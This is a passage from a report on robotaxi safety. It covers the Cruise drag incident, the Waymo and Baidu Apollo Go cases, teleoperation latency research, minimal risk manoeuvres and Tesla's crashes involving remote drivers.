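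The wait would have done little harm, and moving the car 20 feet helped no one. The street had a speed limit of 25 miles an hour, the car was already at the side of the road, and emergency crews arrived within eight minutes and wanted it to stay still.

Koopman suspects that public criticism helped produce a car so quick to clear the road. In August 2023, a line of Cruise robotaxis had stalled in San Francisco's North Beach district, and the company was facing criticism for blocking streets. This is a guess about motives, but it is plausible, because a company that hears complaints only about obstruction has an incentive to shorten every stop, including the few that should be long.

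Cruise's remedy was a software update that did not depend on remote staff. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the regulator's closing summary of its investigation, describes a recall of 950 vehicles in November 2023. Cruise told NHTSA that its software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was, in particular after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. It claimed that a car with the updated software "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The claim is probably right about that collision, since the company could replay the data. Nobody will learn how the update would have performed with other people in other positions, because Cruise has ceased operations.

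### What the remote staff knew

The people who first knew about the drag had the least say in what happened next. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted the city's emergency dispatchers, though a bystander did so two minutes after the crash. About 20 minutes after the crash, Cruise's response team labelled it minor, based on information from Arizona.

According to Cruise, the wider company learned at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath it. An engineer had discovered this by looking at technical data from the remote assistance centre. Meanwhile, the communications team had drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. Staff kept giving the statement to reporters that day, after senior members of the team had learned that it was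 wrong.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It wrote in its order that the pull-over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury to a pedestrian", and accused Cruise of failing to disclose it at a meeting on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video at the meeting, over a poor internet connection, and hadn't pointed out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The firm found no intent to deceive, although it interviewed only Cruise's side. Whatever Cruise's intentions, a remote assistant who sees a person under a car needs a direct line to the emergency services and to whoever can ground the fleet, and the Arizona staff don't seem to have used either.

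### The same sequence in a better order

The Waymo car that struck a pupil in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 stayed where it stopped. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queueing near her school and hurried across the road between two stationary vehicles. The empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 miles an hour. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

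A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and only later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it waited for the police. This decision was easier than the one about the school bus in Austin eleven days earlier, because the girl had got up and left the road, so there was little doubt that the car could move without hurting her.

For the same reason, the collision doesn't show whether a Waymo can detect a person trapped underneath it. The NTSB, whose investigation is still open, hasn't stated how long the car stayed in the lane or whether it waited because its software requires a person's approval after a collision. Still, the same order of events would have spared the woman in San Francisco from being dragged, and it left the car stopped in a slow street outside a school, where traffic can wait.

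### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

By contrast, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped without pulling over, even though there had been no collision to justify staying where they were.

Police in Wuhan began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a briefing early the next morning, they attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure and reported no injuries. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) adds that the cars had stopped in the middle of roads and couldn't move, and that the cause was still under investigation.

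The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, not from that official statement. The officer also said that the doors could open, but that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, described the evening to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. He called customer service repeatedly but nobody answered, and the app still showed his trip as active. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. The trip took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes. Local media also reported passengers being stuck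 for about two hours.

Videos online appeared to show other vehicles running into the back of some of the stopped cars. The police could still be right that no one was injured, but the lack of injuries is a poor measure of how dangerous the stops were. A hundred cars standing in traffic at night could easily have caused injuries.

### Had the cars lost contact?

The police named no cause more specific than a system failure, and Baidu had made no public statement when the first reports came out. The evidence that the cars lost contact is inconclusive. The recorded message mentioned the network, but that may have been a stock phrase. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together pointed to a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems, more than to a failure of the driving software. His reasoning is sensible, but a bad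 software update or a faulty map could also stop many cars at once.

Lu's experience may be the best clue to the cause. His car moved off the carriageway after somebody or something responded to the SOS call, so it could drive by then. If it could have driven all along, it stayed on an elevated road for at least half an hour because it received no signal from outside. But the fault might also have cleared shortly before the car moved. Lost contact is therefore the most likely explanation, but it remains unproven.

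If that explanation is right, the design had a serious weakness. A stop in a live lane can technically count as a minimal risk condition, but a car whose cameras, steering and brakes still work can pull over without a data link. Zhu thinks the cars should have done so. Remote staff would also use that link to rescue the cars, so a car that loses its connection should plan for a long stop.

By 29 April, the Chinese authorities had suspended new robotaxi licences across the industry, barred all companies from adding vehicles to their fleets and called for a review, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). These measures limit growth, so existing cars could evidently stay in use. Semafor gave no end date for either restriction. A limit on fleet size reduces the number of cars that can stop together, but it wouldn't have moved Lu's car to the side of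 the road.

### How dangerous is each kind of stop?

Good crash rates would settle much of this, but Tandon and colleagues don't give any. Their paper collects incidents from news reports, hearings and city filings, which record only the stops that caused trouble. They also describe the Cruise collision as a sudden stop that caused more harm, but Exponent's timeline shows that the car caused the further harm when it moved again.

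The incidents still show several ways a stop can go wrong. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach and blocked them. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over, but in places that partly blocked the road, including a ramp, and they obscured other drivers' view of what was ahead. In San Francisco in 2022, police stopped a car that was driving at night without headlights, and it moved forward again after an officer walked away. Any stopped car can become dangerous again if it restarts while people are close by.

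The danger of stopping in a live lane depends mainly on the speed of the traffic behind. According to Exponent, drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who takes two and a half seconds and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 37 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour, 92 metres from 50 and 148 metres from 70. A bend or a lorry in front may hide a stationary car until the driver is much closer than 148 metres. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so hitting a stopped car at 70 releases nearly eight times as much energy as at 25.

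Moving the car has its own risks, and these don't depend on how long it will stand there afterwards. Let m be the harm to expect from the move itself, c₁ the harm per minute of standing in the lane, and c₂ the harm per minute at the side of the road. Moving is the better choice if the stop will last longer than

m / (c₁ − c₂) minutes.

The numbers below are invented. If there is a 5 per cent chance after a collision that somebody is under the car or right beside it, and moving the car would do that person 1,000 units of harm, the risk adds 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 to m.

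| Situation | m | c₁ | c₂ | Moving is better if the stop lasts longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow street, no collision | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 40 seconds |
| Slow street, after a collision | 51 | 2 | 0.5 | 34 minutes |
| Fast road, no collision | 15 | 50 | 5 | 20 seconds |
| Fast road, after a collision | 65 | 50 | 5 | 87 seconds |

On the slow street, a collision increases the time available to a remote assistant from well under a minute to more than half an hour, which is ample time to look at every camera and phone for help. On the fast road, the assistant has less than a minute and a half, which is still enough for a quick check if somebody answers promptly.

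The check helps because it changes m. If an assistant looks carefully and the chance that somebody is near the car falls from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, m on the slow street drops from 51 to 2, and moving becomes the better choice for any stop longer than 80 seconds. This is roughly what happened in Santa Monica, where the car waited, a person assessed the situation and the car then went to the kerb.

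The Wuhan case resembles the third row of the table. Stopping in a fast lane for half an hour would do 1,500 units of harm, compared with 165 for pulling over and standing at the side for the same time. Even if the pull-over manoeuvre were ten times as risky as the table assumes, pulling over and waiting there would do a fifth of the harm of staying in the lane. The length of a stop can't be known in advance, but when a car has lost its link, there is good reason to expect the stop to last more than 20 seconds.

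### Choosing where to stop

After any collision that may have involved a person, the car should stop in its lane and stay there until somebody has accounted for everyone nearby. The same rule applies on a fast road, but the request for help is more urgent there, and the remote assistant should take it before all others. If nobody can be reached within a minute or so, staying risks a crash with the traffic behind, and moving risks injuring a person who may be underneath. The car should probably then move to the shoulder at walking pace if it has no evidence that it hit a person, but it should stay where it is if it has just lost track of a pedestrian.

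Stopping in lane is also right when the car can no longer sense its surroundings or steer reliably. Cruise had a sensible scale for such faults, described in Exponent's annex. A car with a minor fault could finish its trip and return to the depot, while one with a more serious fault had to pull over. If the driving system partly failed, the car would slow gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and if it failed completely, the car would stop quickly in its lane. The scale is based only on what the car can still do, so a company would need to add the speed of the traffic behind and whether somebody is lying in front of the wheels.

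A car should usually leave a fast lane rather than stop in it, but the freeway work zones that Waymo's cars entered in 2026 are an exception. Behind the cones, there is little or no through traffic, and workers are somewhere ahead. A car that enters one of these zones should stop where it is, or as soon as it is clear of the live lanes, and let a remote assistant or the crew guide it out.

In most other cases of doubt, a car that can see and steer should pull over. A wide shoulder, a parking bay or an empty stretch of kerb protects the car from the traffic behind and lets passengers get out. On a slow street, the car may as well wait in its lane if the doubt will pass within seconds, as it might behind a lorry that is about to leave. Pulling over is a poor choice where the car would block a ramp or a fire station, or hide a crossing from other drivers. Companies could mark such places on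 their maps in advance, but they would also need to check the maps, since a wrong lane edge helped cause the dragging in San Francisco.

Driving slowly to a safer place suits bridges, tunnels and elevated roads that have no shoulder. If traffic is moving at 60 miles an hour, other vehicles approach a car doing 30 with its hazard lights flashing at half the speed they would approach a stopped one. This cuts the energy of a rear-end collision to about a quarter and gives the drivers behind more time to react. In Wuhan, it would have been the natural response for any car that had lost its connection but could otherwise drive and had no space to pull over. It is the wrong response when the brakes or sensors may be faulty, or when the car cannot determine whether the road ahead is safe, since continuing would take it further along that road.

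## Delay and lost connections: experiments on remote driving

The Baidu robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan had probably lost contact with the company, but their own software might still have driven them to the roadside. A car that a person is steering over a data link may have nothing else to control it if the link fails. Even when the link works, the driver sees the road late and the car responds late. Published limits on this delay range from about 100 to 500 milliseconds, partly because researchers count different parts of it.

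### Where half a second goes

The operator of a remotely driven car sees the road with a delay, while a camera captures the scene, software compresses the picture, and a mobile network carries it to the operator's screen. Engineers call this delay glass-to-glass latency, after the glass of the lens and the screen. Motion-to-motion latency is the time between the operator moving the controls and the car responding. End-to-end latency is the sum of the two, excluding the operator's reaction time.

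Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured all three on a research car in Luxembourg. They fixed one gyroscope to the operator's steering wheel to record when it began to turn, and another to the car's steering wheel to record when it began to follow. This switched on a small light in front of the car's camera, and a sensor on the operator's screen recorded when the light appeared there. GPS signals synchronized the clocks at the two ends. The equipment's error was about 4 milliseconds.

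The median end-to-end latency was 498 milliseconds over a commercial 5G network and 516 over 4G. The averages for 5G break down like this:

| Part of the loop | Delay | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms | Remainder of the glass-to-glass delay |
| Preparing the picture for sending | 39 ms | Frame interval plus timed software |
| Network, car to operator | 15 ms | Captured data packets |
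| Unpacking the picture | 10.5 ms | Timed software |
| Screen | 8 ms | Half the refresh interval |
| Operator's steering wheel | 5 ms | Captured USB data |
| Processing the command at both ends | 20 ms | Interval between commands |
| Network, operator to car | 10 ms | Captured data packets |
| Steering actuator | 270 ms | Remainder of the motion-to-motion delay |

A perfect network would have removed only 25 of these 499 milliseconds. The camera and the steering actuator account for nearly 400, although the team estimated both by subtraction. The car stood still throughout, because cables connected the sensors to the computers. Turning the wheels takes more force when a car is stationary, so the actuator might respond faster when the car is moving. The experiment didn't cover the brakes, which could respond faster or slower than the steering.

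Measured latency depends heavily on the method. In earlier work, the same group started and stopped the clock when a magnet on each steering wheel passed a sensor, and the median motion-to-motion latency was close to 800 milliseconds. When the group timed the start of the movement instead, the median was just over 300 milliseconds.

### Delay as distance

A car travels a distance of vτ during a delay, where v is its speed and τ is the delay.

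| Speed | 300 ms | 500 ms | One second of human reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 4.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| 80 km/h | 6.7 m | 11.1 m | 22.2 m |

The delay added by the remote connection can determine whether there is a serious crash. The vehicle travels farther during the human reaction time than during this delay, but a driver in the seat also needs time to react. Suppose a driver in the seat, travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s², would stop just short of an obstacle. A remote driver with the same reactions would hit it at about 27 km/h with an extra 300 milliseconds of delay, and at about 35 km/h with an extra 500 milliseconds.

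### How much delay people can drive with

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The figure comes from a 28-person simulator experiment that Stefan Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019 and that he later included in his dissertation, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (2023). Participants drove round pylons, through a double curve and into a parking space, with fixed delays of 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds. According to the summary in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), the 150-millisecond delay made no significant difference to their driving. At 300 milliseconds they drove clearly worse, especially round the pylons, but often still managed the simple or slow tasks.

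On the harder tasks, performance could have begun to fall anywhere between 150 and 300 milliseconds of delay, so the experiment doesn't show that 299 is safe. A slow parking manoeuvre may be manageable with a delay above 300. Other limits are based on weaker evidence. Provost and colleagues cite a finding that performance starts to degrade at 100 milliseconds and becomes unacceptable after 500, but their source is a 2002 paper on multiplayer computer games.

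Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays and poorer video together in a simulator. Twenty-five people each made five drives past hazards such as a rolling box, a construction site and pedestrians getting off a bus. Four conditions combined an added delay of 100 or 300 milliseconds with video sent at 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. The fifth had no added delay and a much better picture.

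Longer delay and poorer video each increased the strain on the drivers but affected their driving only modestly. With 300 milliseconds of added delay and the better of the two reduced-quality videos, average speed was equivalent to that in the best condition, within a margin of 2 km/h, but with the poorer video it was not.

These results are less reassuring than they look because the simulator added its own delay, a measured average of 413 milliseconds per round trip. The total delays were therefore about 500 to 700 milliseconds, and even the shortest exceeded the supposed limit of 300. The experiment shows the effect of adding to a long delay, but can't show how much harm the first 400 milliseconds had done. Keeping the same speed isn't necessarily good either, because a driver who doesn't slow down as the delay grows has less room to stop.

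*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that people steering a mobile robot drove significantly slower and less accurately once the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. That range overlaps with Neumeier's, but a robot in a test area is much easier to slow down than a car with traffic behind it.

On real roads, delay is one of several problems for remote drivers. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. These interventions were most frequent among remote drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience, who, for instance, braked late for traffic signs or responded impatiently to other road users. Hans and Adamy identified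 delay as one of the difficulties, along with the loss of physical feedback from the car. Remote drivers are also less aware of the scene around the car than someone sitting in it, so a faster link alone would not have prevented all 183 interventions.

### A sharp limit for software

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, replaced the human driver with lane-keeping software at the remote end. In 180 simulated runs, the software steered a car at a target speed of 30 km/h, using only the video from one camera. The researchers delayed the video and, in two conditions, the commands as well. All the delays in the table are one-way, and the measured values include the system's own delay.

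| Delay added to video / commands | Measured video delay | Measured command delay | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 ms | 62 ms | 8–10 ms | 100% |
| 75 / 0 ms | 136 ms | 8–10 ms | 93.3% |
| 150 / 0 ms | 211 ms | 8–10 ms | 50% |
| 225 / 0 ms | 287 ms | 8–10 ms | 36.7% |
| 150 / 75 ms | 211 ms | 83 ms | 30% |
| 225 / 100 ms | 287 ms | 108 ms | 10% |

In Khalil and Kwon's data, the completion rate fell most steeply between 75 and 150 milliseconds of added video delay, by 43 percentage points. It fell by only 13 points between 150 and 225 milliseconds, although Khalil and Kwon place the sharp collapse in that range. In terms of measured delay, the steep decline began somewhere between 136 and 211 milliseconds.

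The drop is steep because the delay makes the software overcorrect. If the car drifts left, the software detects the drift late and steers right for too long. By the time the picture shows the car back in the middle of the lane, it is already heading toward the other side, and the next correction is late as well. If the car takes two seconds to complete a full weave from side to side, a delay of 250 milliseconds puts each correction an eighth of a cycle behind. The car's own response time adds to the delay, and together they can make a correction so late that it pushes the car further in the direction it is already swinging.

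A person can avoid some of this by looking at the bend ahead, steering in advance and waiting to see the result. That may be why Trautmannsheimer's participants could drive with more than twice the delay at which the software failed half its runs, although the routes and tasks differed. The lane-keeping results are therefore poor evidence of how much delay a human driver can handle. But they show that delays in the video and in the commands add up, so a company that measures only the video delay will underestimate the total.

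### Averages and rare long delays

Many experiments hold the delay constant, but delay on mobile networks varies. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis of ITS-G5 and Cellular* (2026) summarises earlier research suggesting that remote drivers tolerate small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. This is plausible, because a driver can learn to steer a quarter of a second early but can't prepare for a delay that keeps changing. The evidence is mixed, however, as variable delay did not consistently make people drive worse in the 2019 experiment.

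Rare long delays are more worrying than small variations in delay. Suppose a video link has a delay of 100 milliseconds for an hour, apart from one freeze of four seconds. The freeze raises the average age of the picture on the screen by only about 2 milliseconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres while the picture is frozen.

Measurements on American roads suggest that long delays are a practical problem. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) streamed recorded camera and laser-scanner data over live 5G networks in Minneapolis, without anyone driving remotely. Their target delays were 100 milliseconds for sensor data sent from the car and 20 milliseconds for commands sent to it. Streaming a single camera feed was feasible in most situations, but occasional long delays still raised safety concerns.

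The delay for each video frame rose by about 48 per cent when the radio signal went from good to poor, and by up to 85 per cent when the connection switched between cells. While the car was turning, the connection sometimes switched back and forth unnecessarily within 15 seconds. One late frame could also delay the frames behind it. Commands took roughly half as long to arrive as sensor data, because commands are small and mobile networks give more capacity to downloads than to uploads.

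This imbalance limits how much a remote driver can see. Four cameras and a laser scanner would need about 309 megabits per second without aggressive compression, but the network with the best latency of the three averaged only 77.7 for uploads. Leaving out the laser scanner would cut the requirement to 32, but the driver would lose its distance measurements.

Demand on the network also multiplies when several cars in one area need a remote driver. The 5G Automotive Association, an industry group, has set a target of ten remotely driven vehicles per square kilometre. *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (2026) notes that field trials have involved few vehicles, often only one, and that it is unclear whether 5G can meet the target. Lowering the video resolution helps more cars share a network, but Trautmannsheimer's results show that a poor picture itself burdens the driver. An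 event like the San Francisco power outage could require the lowest resolution when the streets are hardest to interpret.

### What the companies report

Senator Markey asked seven companies for the delay between their vehicles and their remote staff, both on average and at worst. His office published these one-way figures:

| Company | Average or typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | – |
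| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 ms | – |
| Motional, assistant to vehicle | 80 ms | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

A dash means that the senator's report gives no figure. The report doesn't specify whether each company's figure includes delay from the camera and screen or only from the network, so Motional's 300 milliseconds may include steps that May Mobility's 100 leaves out. It also doesn't specify how often the worst cases occur. Tesla's missing figure matters most, because its remote staff are allowed to drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, while the other companies' staff mainly give advice.

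The report compares these figures with the 300-millisecond limit from the 2019 experiment, but acknowledges that no research has found the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. Remote driving and remote assistance should be treated separately because a remote driver corrects the steering continuously, and delay in those corrections can make the car swing from side to side. In remote assistance, the only effect of delay is that the person's answer is older when it reaches the car.

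When a stopped car requests help to determine whether a lorry is parked, the extra 100 milliseconds each way to Waymo's centres abroad would add 0.2 seconds to a three-second exchange. The quality of the answer matters far more, as in Austin. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the network requirements of remote assistance as "slightly looser" than those of remote control, which seems to understate the difference for a question of this kind.

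Delay matters again when an assistant judges a gap in moving traffic, as in the LAVQA simulations, or must watch a moving car and stop it in time. A sensible limit on delay in remote assistance would therefore depend on the question and on whether the car is moving. The car could attach a time to each question and reject any answer that arrives after the scene has changed.

### When the link fails

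When an automated car loses contact with a remote assistant, it loses only a source of advice. Several companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would then enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. When a remote operator is driving, the car must first detect that it has lost its driver.

The car can detect a lost connection by timing the gaps between commands. The Luxembourg system sends a command every 10 milliseconds, so a silence of 200 milliseconds means about 20 are missing. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time, and would travel 13.9 metres if it waited a full second. But if the limit is too short, the car will brake for interruptions the driver would barely notice, perhaps with traffic close behind.

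A link can also fail in one direction. If the video freezes while commands still get through, the car keeps receiving steering inputs from someone looking at an old picture. The car therefore needs confirmation that recent frames have reached the screen. Khalil and Kwon's test system stamps each frame with the time it was sent, and its remote software brakes if the frames become too old. A human driver's workstation could provide this confirmation by returning the timestamp of the latest displayed frame with every command.

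The next step is the minimal risk manoeuvre. Braking in a straight line is the easiest to build, but on a bend it takes the car out of its lane, and on a straight road the danger is a rear-end collision. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the second needs a gap at least as long as its driver's reaction time, so a driver who follows one second behind and takes a second and a half to react will hit the car in front if that car brakes as hard as it can.

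When a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes, gentler braking gives the driver behind more time to react but carries the car further with no one in control. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations in which some of the same researchers varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time on an urban road. They concluded that straight-line braking was unsafe there, with a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would.

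Another approach is to prepare for a lost connection. In the "free corridor" method, which researchers proposed more than a decade ago, the remote driver always keeps a clear path ahead that is long enough for the car to stop in. If the link fails, the car brakes along that path. From 50 km/h, braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 32 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before it detects the failure. This protects against obstacles that were visible when the connection dropped, but a cyclist can still enter the corridor a moment later. The method also doesn't prevent a driver behind from hitting the braking car.

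Recovery begins once the car has stopped. Commands delayed in the network must not take effect when the link returns, because they were meant for an earlier situation. The remote driver should have to check the car's surroundings again and deliberately resume control, since people may have walked up to it in the meantime. If the link doesn't return, somebody has to go to the car, which is a strong reason for it to stop out of traffic.

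### Driving only where the car can stop by itself

Companies and researchers often present remote driving as a way to get an automated car through places its software can't handle. Brettin and colleagues use the example of a construction site, where the automated driving system calls a remote driver on arrival and takes over again at the far end. If the link fails halfway through, the remote driver can't stop the car safely, and the only alternative is the automated system, which called the remote driver because it wasn't designed for construction sites.

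Choosing roads with good coverage makes a lost connection less likely, but can't rule it out. The company doesn't control the masts or the number of people using them, and a second network may fail at the same time. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose instead that remote driving should be possible only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link. They apply the same condition to remote assistance if the assistant guides the car beyond what its automated driving system can handle.

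A separate onboard system, built only for emergency stops, could perform the manoeuvre. In one example, both the automated driving system and the remote driver can drive on a highway at up to 80 km/h in dry weather. The emergency-stop system also works in rain, so a remote driver may continue in rain that the automated driving system can't handle. Neither onboard system can handle snow, so remote driving isn't allowed in snow, however good the connection.

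The proposal makes safety easier to demonstrate because the company only has to prove what the car will do when the mobile network fails, instead of proving that the network will never fail. Germany's rules for remotely driven vehicles already require a function for minimal risk manoeuvres but don't specify its design in detail.

The main objection to the stopping system is that it may be almost as hard to build as the automated driving system it backs up. To stop safely in a construction site, a car has to recognise workers, barriers and a lane that may have moved. Brettin and colleagues concede that their system would in effect be Level 4, so remote driving could no longer extend automated driving without limit. Even so, finding a safe place to stop within a few seconds is a narrower task than driving through the whole site.

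The task gets much easier at low speed. A car moving at 10 miles an hour and braking at 3 metres per second squared stops in a little over three metres. In a closed lane with no traffic behind, simple braking at that speed might be safe enough, as long as the car can also detect people in front of it. Brettin and colleagues reject braking without any analysis of the surroundings, rightly for ordinary traffic. But when a stuck car only needs to move a few metres, applying their condition strictly could prevent a useful manoeuvre and leave the car where it does more harm.

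They also mention possible exceptions, such as a passenger in immediate danger or a natural disaster, where driving on without a backup might prevent something worse. The proposal is a conceptual argument in a preprint, and nobody has tested a complete system of this kind against it. One of the four authors works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars. Still, the basic condition seems right for any road with moving traffic, because it applies however often the network fails.

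### Predictive displays and lower speeds

A predictive display shows the remote driver where the car will be when the next command takes effect, instead of where it was when the camera took the picture. The computer can predict the car's own movement quite well over half a second from the car's speed and the commands already on their way. The display should reduce the driver's tendency to oversteer.

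Other people's movements are harder to predict. The LAVQA overlay tried to predict them, but it helped much less at 400 milliseconds of delay than at 200. A display can also make a risky prediction look certain, so it needs to show how uncertain the prediction is.

Slowing down works whether or not the prediction is right. Neumeier designed an algorithm that recommends lower speeds as network delay rises, taking into account the distance to the vehicle ahead, the braking distance and the sharpness of bends. The effect on braking follows from the formula for stopping distance,

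D = v(r + τ) + v²/(2a),

where r is the driver's reaction time, τ the end-to-end latency and a the braking rate. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver in the seat needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A remote driver can stop in the same distance from 45 km/h with a delay of 300 milliseconds, and from about 42 km/h with 500.

A predictable delay of 500 milliseconds requires only a small reduction in speed. Freezes come without warning, so to allow for a two-second freeze on top of that delay, the remote driver would have to stay below about 25 km/h all the time. This may be acceptable on a quiet street. On a fast road, such a slow car would endanger the traffic behind it, so the car needs to be able to stop safely by itself.

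## Remote drivers taking over a stuck car: Tesla's crashes, 2025–2026

Tesla allows remote drivers to free stuck cars at low speed, and they have hit a metal fence, a construction barricade, a tree stump, a parked car and a dumpster, all at less than 10 miles an hour. The harm was small each time. Slow remote driving looks fairly safe because a car at walking pace travels less than a metre during half a second of delay. For the same reason, delay alone is a poor explanation for crashes at such speeds.

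### Tesla's last resort

Tesla has run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in each car. It has also run them in Dallas and Houston since April 2026. In a letter to Senator Markey dated 26 March 2026, Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, wrote that when a car or passenger requests help, remote staff can send the car guidance, change its path or destination, restart its systems, or "nudge" it a short distance forwards or backwards. If none of that works, they may drive it.

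Steakley calls this "the final escalation maneuver". A remote driver can take control only at 2 miles an hour or less, and the car then goes no faster than 10. Elsewhere in the letter she gives a stricter condition, that direct control starts only from a standstill. The car also limits acceleration and checks the connection and its own condition before accepting commands. She doesn't mention a check for obstacles, but her list gives only examples.

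Remote driving is meant to move a car out of "a compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a field worker. That is a reasonable aim, since it might have cleared some streets sooner during the San Francisco power outage, when Waymo's staff had to retrieve dozens of cars by hand.

Shi and colleagues note that a German working group calls this arrangement event-based remote driving, because a person drives only the stretch that the automated system can't handle. The nudges are harder to classify because Steakley doesn't explain whether the automated driving system plans the short movement itself or carries out the person's command.

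Waymo's unused 2-mile-an-hour tool is much more limited. It moves a stopped car a short distance, at fixed steering angles, from the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road onto the shoulder. Aurora has no such tool. Interiano wrote that neither Aurora's staff nor an outsider can remotely control one of its trucks on the road. This is a security advantage, because an attacker could try to take control of a vehicle that accepts steering commands over a data link.

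### The five crashes

| When and where | What the car hit | Speed | On board |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph | Safety monitor |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | Safety monitor |
| May 2026, Houston | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph | No passenger |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | No passenger |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph | No passenger |

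The first two crashes became public only in May 2026. Until then, Tesla had redacted the narrative in every robotaxi crash report it filed with NHTSA, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*.

In the July 2025 crash, the car had stopped at the side of a street and wouldn't go forward, so the monitor asked for help. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that the remote driver accelerated, turned left, and drove up the kerb into the fence. The monitor had minor injuries but did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

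In January 2026 the monitor wanted help with navigation. Asianet Newsable reports that the remote driver took control while the car was stationary and drove it straight into a barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* confirms that neither car was carrying passengers.

Both drives began from a stop and stayed under 10 miles an hour, within the limits Tesla later described to the senator. Each car also had a monitor on board who could see the street directly but didn't prevent the crash. A monitor who has just handed the problem to a remote driver may reasonably expect that driver to deal with it, and has little time to reconsider at 8 miles an hour.

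The Houston crash appeared in the data that Electrek reported in July. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) reproduces the NHTSA record. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road, then "entered a grassy slope" while receiving remote support. The operator kept trying to recover it and hit the stump. It is unclear from the wording whether the software steered the car onto the grass before the operator took over or the operator steered it there.

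Two more crashes followed in August. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays a later Electrek article, describes a car in Dallas that had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. A remote driver moved the car forward, and it touched the SUV. In Austin, a remote driver hit a dumpster while taking a car down an alley between the dumpster and a utility pole.

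*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, still counted five such crashes among 43 robotaxi crash reports on 24 November. It also notes that Tesla filed all five with its automated driving system marked as "verified engaged". The three reports from 2026, which involve driverless cars, list the operator as remote in another field. The two older reports don't mark a remote operator, so anyone using the data to judge Tesla's software has to read the narratives to find out who was driving.

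### What can five crashes show?

Tesla's crash reports include remote interventions only when there was a collision, so Electrek's remark that every intervention in them ended in one doesn't show how risky remote driving is. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote drivers free a car without hitting anything. Five crashes would mean a rate of one in 20 if there had been 100 remote drives, or one in 2,000 if there had been 10,000.

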